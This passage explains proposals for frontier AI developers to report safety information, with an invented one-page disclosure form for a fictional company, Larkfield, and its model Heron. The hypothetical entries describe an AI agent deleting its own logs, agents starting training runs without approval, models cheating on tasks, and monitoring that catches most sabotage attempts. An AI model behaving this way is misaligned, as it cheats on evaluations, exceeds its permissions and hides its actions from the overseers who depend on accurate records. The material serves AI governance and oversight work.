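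*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes in detail what developers should report and to whom. Only governments would receive descriptions of current and planned training runs. Governments, other developers and independent experts would all receive reports on safety tests, near misses, evidence of dangerous abilities, and failures of a company's own procedures. A developer would receive its rivals' reports only if it filed its own, which would give companies a reason to take part. The general public would not receive the reports, so someone would still have to produce a version for ordinary readers.

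### A one-page annual form

The table shows what such a version might look like, with invented entries for Larkfield and Heron. The regulator would set the questions, and the company would have to answer every one.

| Question | Larkfield's answer for 2027 | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | Novices completed 21 of 60 planning tasks with Heron and 15 of 60 without it | Outside evaluator |
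| Cyberattacks | Completed 9 of 40 simulated attacks | Nobody outside Larkfield |
| Sabotage of safety research | Not tested | – |
| Cheating on a standard set of tasks | 3.6% of runs (95% interval 1.5% to 6.9%) | Outside evaluator |
| Safeguards against weapons requests | 18 of 1,500 attempts succeeded, as did 31 of 100 attackers allowed 20 attempts each; typical fix took 4 days | Outside evaluator, except the time to fix |
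| Near misses | 3 in 2.1 million internal agent runs; slowest took 19 days to notice; Larkfield reviewed 60% of logs | Regulator inspected one case |
| Use before release | About nine weeks; agents could start training runs without approval until May | Regulator |
| Main safety argument | Monitoring will stop sabotage if it catches 95% of attempts; it caught 57 of 60 | Outside evaluator |
| Weakened commitments | Raised the danger threshold for biological help on 2 April | Published framework |
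| Information withheld | Prompts that defeated the safeguards, details of the planning tasks | Regulator has the full version |
| Ties to the evaluator | Larkfield's staff provided 12% of its income | Evaluator's accounts |

In the biological trial, Heron appears to raise the success rate by 10 percentage points, but the confidence interval runs from about −6 to 26, so a regulator might order a larger trial. A journalist could ask why Larkfield did not test for sabotage in a year when one of its agents deleted its own logs.

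The form needs to require companies to disclose how much they monitor, because the number of near misses they report depends on it. Larkfield found three in the logs it reviewed. If the unreviewed logs were similar, the total would probably be about five. A rival that reviewed 2 per cent of its logs might report none and look safer.

Companies would also need to update some answers during the year, because they replace their models often. Larkfield could fill in the test results and safeguard rates at each release, and the near misses and weakened commitments once a year.
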